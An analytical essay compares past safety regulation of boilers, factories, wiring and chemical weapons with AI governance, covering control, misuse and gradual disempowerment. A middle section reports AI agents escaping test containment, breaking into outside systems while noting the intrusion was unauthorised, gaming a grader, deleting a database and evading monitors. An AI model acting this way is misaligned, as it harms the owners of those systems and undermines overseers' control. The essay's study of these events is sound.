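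In 1852 the U.S. Congress set up a federal inspection service under nine supervisors appointed by the president, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. Inspectors tested each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and could order changes at any time. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. Congress denied papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply.

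Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared boiler explosions on the western rivers with the distance people travelled there. They found that the 1838 act had no measurable effect. After the 1852 act, explosions fell from an average of about 8 per billion person-miles over the previous five years to a little over 2. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because builders had been improving pumps, gauges and boilers since the 1820s, and the rate had already fallen from about 80 in 1825. By extending the earlier trend, Langlois and colleagues projected rates without the act that average about 6 for 1853–60. On that estimate, the act prevented more than half of the explosions that would otherwise have happened.

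Research probably helped too. Between 1831 and 1836 the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Few boatmen heard about it, since only 500 copies of the separate report were printed, but a government summary in 1849 had a print run of 10,000. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have improved safety more than the regulations did.

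The early results also show how easily people can misjudge a new rule. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a promoter of the 1852 act boasted that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months. The figures in Langlois and colleagues' paper imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1852, 10 in 1853 and 114 in 1854. A single bad explosion could reverse a year's improvement. The worst came in 1865, when the overloaded *Sultana* blew up near Memphis after a hasty boiler repair and killed more than 1,100 people.

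### Boilers on land

Factory boilers went without such inspection for much longer. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports 2 recorded explosions in the first decade of the century and 483 in the 1860s, when they killed 710 people. Some workers put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure. A factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

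Manchester's steam users set up a private inspection association in 1855, partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". It invited 635 firms, of which 271 had joined by its launch. Insurance companies soon offered inspections as well, but by 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than a fifth of the country's boilers, and probably the safer ones. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could refuse to renew the policy but could not stop the owner from using the boiler.

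Parliament finally passed the *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882* (Irish Statute Book), which required owners to report an explosion within 24 hours and allowed the Board of Trade to hold an inquiry, but did not require inspections. Deaths fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to about 31 a year in 1882–85, but most of that fall came before the act could have had any effect. Bartrip mentions stronger steel, better construction and private inspection as possible causes. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in 1895 that about one boiler in 2,000 still exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871, but he admitted that he did not know how many boilers there were.

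American factories relied on insurers too. According to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, the Hartford insurance company counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. Insurers paid for the damage, so they had a strong reason to prevent explosions. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, reported around 1916 that they spent about half of their premium income on inspections. Inspectors found nearly 179,000 defects in 1915, and over the previous decade more than a tenth of defects were dangerous.

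*Engineering History*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that no state had a legal code for boilers until after a 1905 explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Massachusetts passed a law in 1907, and ASME published a model code in 1915. ASME says 49 states have since adopted parts of the code by law. State inspectors formed the National Board to apply it uniformly, with the aim of "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". *Boiler Accident Reports*, in ACHR News, counts 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels in the ten years from 1992, or about 13 a year. Annual deaths had fallen twentyfold since 1880, though electric motors had also replaced many factory boilers.

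### Factories and wiring

Britain had laws on child labour in cotton mills from 1802, but it left enforcement to local magistrates and the visitors they appointed. Some magistrates owned mills, and few owners faced prosecution. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under 13 to nine hours a day. It also provided for four inspectors, who worked for the central government and could enter any mill the Act covered.

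The economic historian Clark Nardinelli found that children under 13 made up about 13% of cotton workers in 1835 and about 5% in 1838. Some of that fall came from misreported ages. England did not register births until 1837, so surgeons often guessed a child's age from height or teeth, and parents who needed the wages had reason to lie. Nardinelli also thought that new machinery and rising incomes were already reducing child labour, and that the act sped this up. Even so, the inspectors made a difference that three decades of earlier law had not. But their powers were narrow. In 1844 Parliament required textile mills to fence their machinery, yet Bartrip notes that inspectors still had no authority over a boiler in the same building.

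Insurers were the first to govern how electricity was used. Arc lamps threw off sparks, and many early installers did not insulate their wires properly. Insurers of New England textile mills reportedly counted 23 electrical fires in six months among 65 mills with electric lighting. In 1881 New York's fire insurers issued wiring rules, and owners who ignored them risked higher premiums or no cover. In 1894 William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, opened a testing laboratory for insurers. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark is still on many American appliances. Engineers, insurers and manufacturers agreed on a national code in 1897, and cities and states later wrote it into law.

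Public authorities were slower, even though the danger was easy to see. In 1884 New York State ordered companies to bury their wires in the city, but they delayed and went to court. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street, in front of a lunchtime crowd. Within months, city workers were cutting the wires down. It is hard to say how many lives the wiring codes saved, because electric light spread quickly and replaced gas and oil lamps, which caused fires of their own.

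### Chemical weapons

Governments banned the use of chemicals as weapons but allowed the chemical industry to continue. Factories need phosgene to make some plastics, and it was also the deadliest gas of the First World War. Governments could not have abolished phosgene without giving up much else that depends on it.

Bans on use alone had a mixed record. European powers agreed in 1899 not to fire shells designed to spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915 and argued that it had fired no shells. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in that war. Iraq had accepted the Geneva Protocol's ban on use but gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988.

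The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only an amount consistent with that purpose. Because purpose is hard to observe, the treaty also lists specific chemicals, and inspectors visit the plants that make them. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, but Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. The treaty has been a considerable success, but it no longer controls only use, because governments had to add controls on production to make it work.

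### Conditions that helped

| Problem | First law, proposal or private scheme | First rule with working enforcement | Delay | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, United States | 1824 | 1852 | 28 years | Federal inspectors |
| Child labour in British mills | 1802 | 1833 | 31 years | National inspectors |
| Factory boilers, United States | 1866 | 1907, in Massachusetts | 41 years | State inspectors, alongside insurers |
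| Electric wiring, United States | 1881 | 1881, in New York | Under a year | Insurers, later cities and states |
| Chemical weapons | 1899 | 1997 | 98 years | International inspectors |

The dates are debatable, especially for wiring, where good rules didn't become national until 1897. But insurers clearly acted sooner than legislatures, because they lost money on every fire and didn't need a majority in Congress.

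The accidents were also hard to hide. Everyone in town heard a boiler explode, and the wreckage usually showed who owned the boiler. Mills stayed in one place, and steamboats had to dock at ports where inspectors worked. Most importantly, the accidents were usually small enough for engineers to learn from the first hundred and prevent some later ones.

Many uses of AI meet these conditions reasonably well. A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis has an address, a licence and an insurer, and a pattern of missed cancers will eventually show up in its records. AI is harder to supervise when the harm is spread across many people, as when a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants who never learn why. Insurers may not help much either. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from business liability cover, and an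 insurer that uses them has little reason to inspect how its customers use the technology.

### The case for resilience

Crime and sabotage fit these conditions worst, so Kapoor and Narayanan do not rely on workplace rules to address them. Their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute made resilience the "overarching approach to catastrophic risks". Their 2026 essay for the institute separates misuse from their argument about jobs. Slow adoption protects workers, but they concede that attackers do not have to wait for widespread adoption. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether society has prepared.

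Their main example is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and getting better at sending out fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Some testing tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it crashes, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

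That precedent is good but limited. A fuzzer typically finds a crash, and a skilled person must then work out whether the crash is useful for a break-in. The newest models can also do much of that work, which removes a step that used to keep amateurs out. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may again favour attackers for a time. They want bug bounties and AI-assisted testing to reach schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies.

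Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as information. So governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by attempting an attack. These measures would help even if the attacker never used AI.

These proposals seem sensible, though several are closer to nonproliferation than the word "resilience" suggests. Screening DNA orders denies a dangerous input to people who shouldn't have it, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. The screening also has to be kept up to date. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past commercial screening software. They worked with the suppliers on a fix, but the updated software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

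Kapoor and Narayanan also think nonproliferation is brittle, because one breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat it. They acknowledge that governments have neglected the alternative, resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government is bad at, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. This is a problem for their own proposal, because if the government cannot organise help for hospitals before attackers have the tools, a few months of restricted access may be the only defence those hospitals get.

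### Derek Thompson's objection

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agrees with much of this. He calls the original essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI and thinks the economy has so far behaved as the essay predicted. He also accepts that a new technology normally goes through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up, as coal mining and meatpacking did.

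According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson objects that AI's dangers are emergent, because new abilities appear as models improve and even the developers do not know in advance what they will be. Carmakers, by contrast, do not build a faster car and then discover that it has gained an unrelated ability. He concludes that AI is abnormal, and that governments may need extraordinary rules to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Two weeks before his essay, the notes to his podcast episode *The Most Powerful and Dangerous AI Model Yet* (Thompson, 2026) described Claude Mythos as able to conceal its reasoning and invent false explanations of what it was doing.

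Kapoor and Narayanan answer that he never specifies the rules. They ask whether he would restrict open-weight models, require approval for each release, or limit where researchers may travel. They expect that, without a stated limit, each new capability will lead to demands for more power. They recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress later narrowed the offence to cover only people who knowingly helped a crime.

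It is fair to ask for a limit, but that doesn't answer the point about emergence. The history of boilers is a better reply. Steamboat builders in the 1830s did not understand why their boilers exploded either, and regulation still worked, because society could survive the accidents and study them. Ignorance of a danger does not by itself justify extraordinary measures. The case for them is much stronger if the first surprise could also be very large, and Thompson's argument depends on that second claim. Ordinary law can deal with a model that unexpectedly turns out to be good at tax fraud, but it may not be enough for one that unexpectedly helps a novice make a contagious virus.

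### Present law

The European Union's AI Act regulates both the uses of AI and its developers. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets rules for high-risk ones, such as hiring and credit. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful models (by default, any that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train) must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the developers' duties since August 2025. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The rules for hiring and credit will therefore start more than two years after the developers' duties did.

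The high-risk rules resemble factory law, since they apply in settings that somebody can inspect. The duties on makers are more like the boiler codes, which cover both how manufacturers build boilers and how owners run them. Even the 1852 steamboat act required makers to use iron plate stamped with its quality. So Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for regulating use has less support from history than it might seem, because the most successful safety regimes regulated both manufacture and use. But nobody can yet write a rule for AI models equivalent to a required thickness for a boiler's walls, which engineers were eventually able to calculate.

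California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Both resemble Britain's act of 1882, which required owners to report boiler explosions but did not require boilers to be inspected. Reporting can still be useful, because regulators need to know what is going wrong before they can write good rules.

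A compulsory outside audit is closer to a boiler inspection. California's legislature voted in 2024 to require yearly audits for the largest models, but the governor vetoed the bill. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, with discouraging results. Researchers checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, since employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. The 1852 steamboat act gave owners no such choice, because inspectors came to the boats.

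The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. According to the Associated Press and other outlets, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and create a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its closest precedent is the Manchester association of 1855, whose inspectors could only advise. The accord covers most of the leading American developers, whereas Manchester's inspectors never reached the careless owners. But it gives nobody the power to take a model out of service if an auditor finds it dangerous.

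### Where control of use fails

Rules on use fail when one person can do irreversible harm. The 1852 steamboat act was a success because it prevented perhaps 60% of explosions. If a country would otherwise suffer five engineered pandemics in a century, an equally effective rule would still leave two. Punishing those responsible for the first would not help much, and repeated pandemics are too harmful a way to learn how to prevent them. Patel's proposal to ban destructive acts, whatever tools people use, is adequate for fraud and most hacking but not for engineered pandemics.

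They also fail when nobody can find the user. In June 1994 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. Nine months later the cult attacked the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 more. Aum had land, factory buildings and truckloads of chemicals, which the police could in principle have noticed sooner. Someone running an open-weight model on a private computer leaves much less to notice, and investigators may be unable to arrest a criminal gang abroad even after they identify it.

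Most uses of AI fall into neither category, so ordinary law can govern much of how AI is used. For the exceptions, someone has to act before the harm occurs, by screening the materials an attacker needs or keeping the most dangerous functions out of public models. Screening can still work after a capable open-weight model appears, because someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain the DNA. A cyberattack has no comparable physical step, so defence depends on whether people have fixed their software in time.

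## Where AI differs from every earlier case

AI systems can now take harmful steps that nobody ordered. Governments wrote the rules for boilers and factories for owners and operators, because the machines themselves did not try to get around safety controls. AI may also eventually make many workers, soldiers and taxpayers unnecessary. Governments had to take some account of ordinary people because factories, armies and treasuries depended on them. Electricity, computing and nuclear weapons neither took harmful steps of their own nor ended this dependence, so comparisons with them could mislead on both points.

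### Agents that exceeded their tasks

The largest known incident involved OpenAI models in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that models in internal cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to keep them offline, then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. Agents that were supposed to work separately shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some wrote in their reasoning that the intrusion was probably unauthorised, but continued. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

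The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the answer they needed, because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it.

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A testing partner had mistakenly left the internet connected, although Claude had been told it was offline. In July the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to have taken real systems for part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, it judged that description too generous, and now says the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let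 them continue. When researchers reran parts of the worst case with stronger hints that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had originally stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic says it found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

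Milder versions have happened outside laboratories. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine job and deleted a company's database along with its backups. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

### A new kind of actor, or a machine that needs better controls

A former OpenAI safety worker, writing in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, concludes that AI has not become sentient but is no longer "simply a tool of its wielder". Ordinary software can also do great unintended damage. In 2012 a faulty trading program cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. But that program repeated one mistake until somebody stopped it, whereas OpenAI's agents tried one route after another until they found one that worked. Containing such agents therefore requires anticipating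 how they might get around each barrier.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology). They distinguish alignment, which means changing an AI system so that it is less likely to do harm, from control, which means limiting what it can do from outside. Control includes restricting an agent's access, monitoring it and being able to shut it down. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, to invest in better methods and usable tools, and to organise themselves to make sure their staff use them. They think control is still an unsolved problem, but are cautiously optimistic that it can keep pace with the models.

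Recent incidents give good reason to stress organisation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed. Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own only after OpenAI's disclosure, and in August it found the earliest, which dated from January. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

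The same record is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. Calling control an organisational task identifies the problem, but it gives little reason to expect a solution if two of the leading companies neglected known safeguards.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control can be enough without alignment. Anthropic's tests of its monitors partly support each side. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. Another set, which review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. This differs from a faulty pressure gauge, which can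 give a false reading but doesn't produce arguments to support it.

The incidents show that AI agents can carry out long, harmful sequences of actions that nobody ordered, and that their makers can overlook this for months. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the models were running with reduced safeguards and had been told to hack something. They also do not show that agents have lasting goals of their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rated them Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 4. Agents that resisted being shut down, or repeatedly broke out of well-built containment, would be stronger evidence that people were losing control.

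Some critics object to the words used to describe AI. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* quotes the lawyer Petra Molnar, who accuses companies of "responsibility laundering". She says they describe AI as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but as a misused tool when the harm is mundane.

English law once blamed machines too. A coroner's jury could declare that an object had caused a death, and the owner had to forfeit it or pay its value. After a railway crash in Berkshire in 1841, a jury set this payment at £1,000 for the engine and wagons. In 1846 Parliament abolished the practice and gave victims' families a right to sue whoever was at fault. Even if AI agents are actors, the companies running them can be liable, as employers often are for what their employees do at work.

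The comparison with industry therefore works fairly well where a known company runs the agents. It works less well if an agent built on an open-weight model does the damage and nobody can find its operator, or the operator cannot pay. The comparison with the atomic bomb is weaker, because it relies on the assumption that whoever holds the weapon decides what it does. A government that took over an AI laboratory would still have to stop the agents from exceeding their orders.

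### How workers gained a hold on industrialisation

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that better technology raises wages only if it makes workers more valuable to employers, for example by creating new jobs for them, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Both conditions were weak in early industrial Britain. Textile machines replaced skilled workers, Parliament banned unions until 1824, and few workers could vote.

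Conditions improved later in the century. Railways and engineering works created new kinds of jobs, and workers organised. The Reform Act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate by giving the vote to many working men in the towns. Unions gained secure legal status in 1871, and in 1875 Parliament ended criminal penalties for workers who broke their contracts. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the combination of useful technology and political pressure for rising pay, safer working conditions and stronger factory laws.

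The effects of power and productivity are hard to separate, but the 1875 reform helps. Until then, about 10,000 workers a year faced prosecution for offences such as leaving a job early. The economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in 2013 that wages rose more after the reform in counties where prosecutions had been common. Those counties had no obvious technological advantage over the others in 1875, so the change in the law probably explains much of the difference.

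The Luddites had much less success. After their attacks on machines and the murder of a mill owner, the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The Luddites had no vote and no legal union, and mill owners could replace some of them with machines. If the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, refused to work, an owner could install shearing frames. London's dockers were in a stronger position in 1889, because employers could not unload ships without them. They struck for about five weeks and won most of their demands, including sixpence an hour.

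The contrast isn't perfect. Farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in 1830 seem to have delayed the machines' return in parts of southern England, although courts transported nearly 500 rioters to Australia. Being needed also gave workers leverage only if they were free to refuse work. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, who could not leave or strike without facing violence.

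### If firms and states need fewer people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if governments and markets no longer needed people. People influence both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because neither can work without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

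They argue that people in general could lose economic and political influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Firms that let AI make decisions quickly and cheaply would take business from firms that kept people in charge, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. Companies could then use their profits to lobby against laws protecting human workers, so people's loss of economic influence would lead to a loss of political influence.

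Governments now depend on their citizens for taxes. If AI produced most of a country's output, the state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to educate its people or keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which fund themselves from income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of soldiers and elites without taxing everyone else.

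Governments also depend on people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed. This check is unreliable, though. In Beijing in 1989 a general refused to lead his troops against the Tiananmen Square protesters, and the government found other commanders who would. A ruler with automated police and soldiers would not need commanders who were willing to obey.

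The obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Who could cut off the payments is therefore a real concern, but the payments would still be worth making, because people with neither wages nor payments would have even less power. Giving citizens shares in AI companies might help, though shareholders also rely on the state to protect their property.

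Rising wages would not disprove the theory. The paper includes a simple model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. While AI does most of a job, the remaining human work limits how much gets done, so it becomes more valuable. Once AI can do nearly all of that work too, people compete with machines for what is left and can charge little more than the machines cost.

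### Reasons to doubt it

Human labour may remain necessary for a long time. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan bases this expectation on his argument that AI will spread slowly. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Kapoor predicted that controlling AI would become a growing part of people's jobs.

That would give societies time, but workers can lose leverage well before they lose every job. Britain had roughly 80,000 registered dock workers in the 1950s and fewer than 10,000 by 1989, after shipping containers had replaced much of their work. The government ended their job guarantees that year, and a strike against the decision failed. Dockers on the American West Coast had agreed in 1960 to accept new machinery in return for about $29 million towards pensions and guaranteed pay. They did better partly because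 they negotiated while employers still needed their cooperation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Mass unemployment could interrupt it. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, so a collapse in wages might leave AI companies short of customers and investors. That could delay AI progress or give governments a reason to intervene, though a wealthy state or a few large firms might still pay for further development.

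Voters would also keep their legal power. Pensioners mostly neither work nor fight, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This is the best everyday evidence against the theory, although pensioners have the support of younger workers who expect to retire themselves. Norway is also encouraging, since it was a democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needs its workers, so it has not faced the full problem.

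AI could also strengthen citizens by helping them understand a law, contest an official decision or search public records for corruption. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may gain more from a good model than a landlord who already has a lawyer. Whether this shifts the balance of power depends on what more powerful parties can do with AI, since better advice on how to appeal is of limited use if the government can ignore the courts.

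### What to measure

Labour's share of national income is the most obvious indicator. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as stable at around 60% for over a century. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for businesses outside farming, however, it averaged 64% between 1947 and 2000 and fell to about 58% in 2010, before today's AI existed. Another fall would therefore prove little by itself. A fall would be more worrying if it were fastest in the industries that used AI most, while their output grew and their wages and employment declined.

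Kulveit and colleagues also want to track AI's share of economic output and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Companies would have to disclose much of this data. They would also need an agreed test for who made a decision, because a manager who approves every AI recommendation in a few seconds has only formal control.

Tax data are easier to get. In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes brought in more than four fifths of US federal revenue, much of it from wages. A lasting shift towards taxes on company profits would therefore show that the government was becoming less dependent on people's work.

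Researchers would then have to test whether governments that depended less on taxes on work also treated citizens worse. The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries exporting more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011, after following countries over much longer periods, that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. If taxes on work dwindled and governments kept holding fair elections and paying for schools, Kulveit and colleagues would be wrong about the most important step in their argument.
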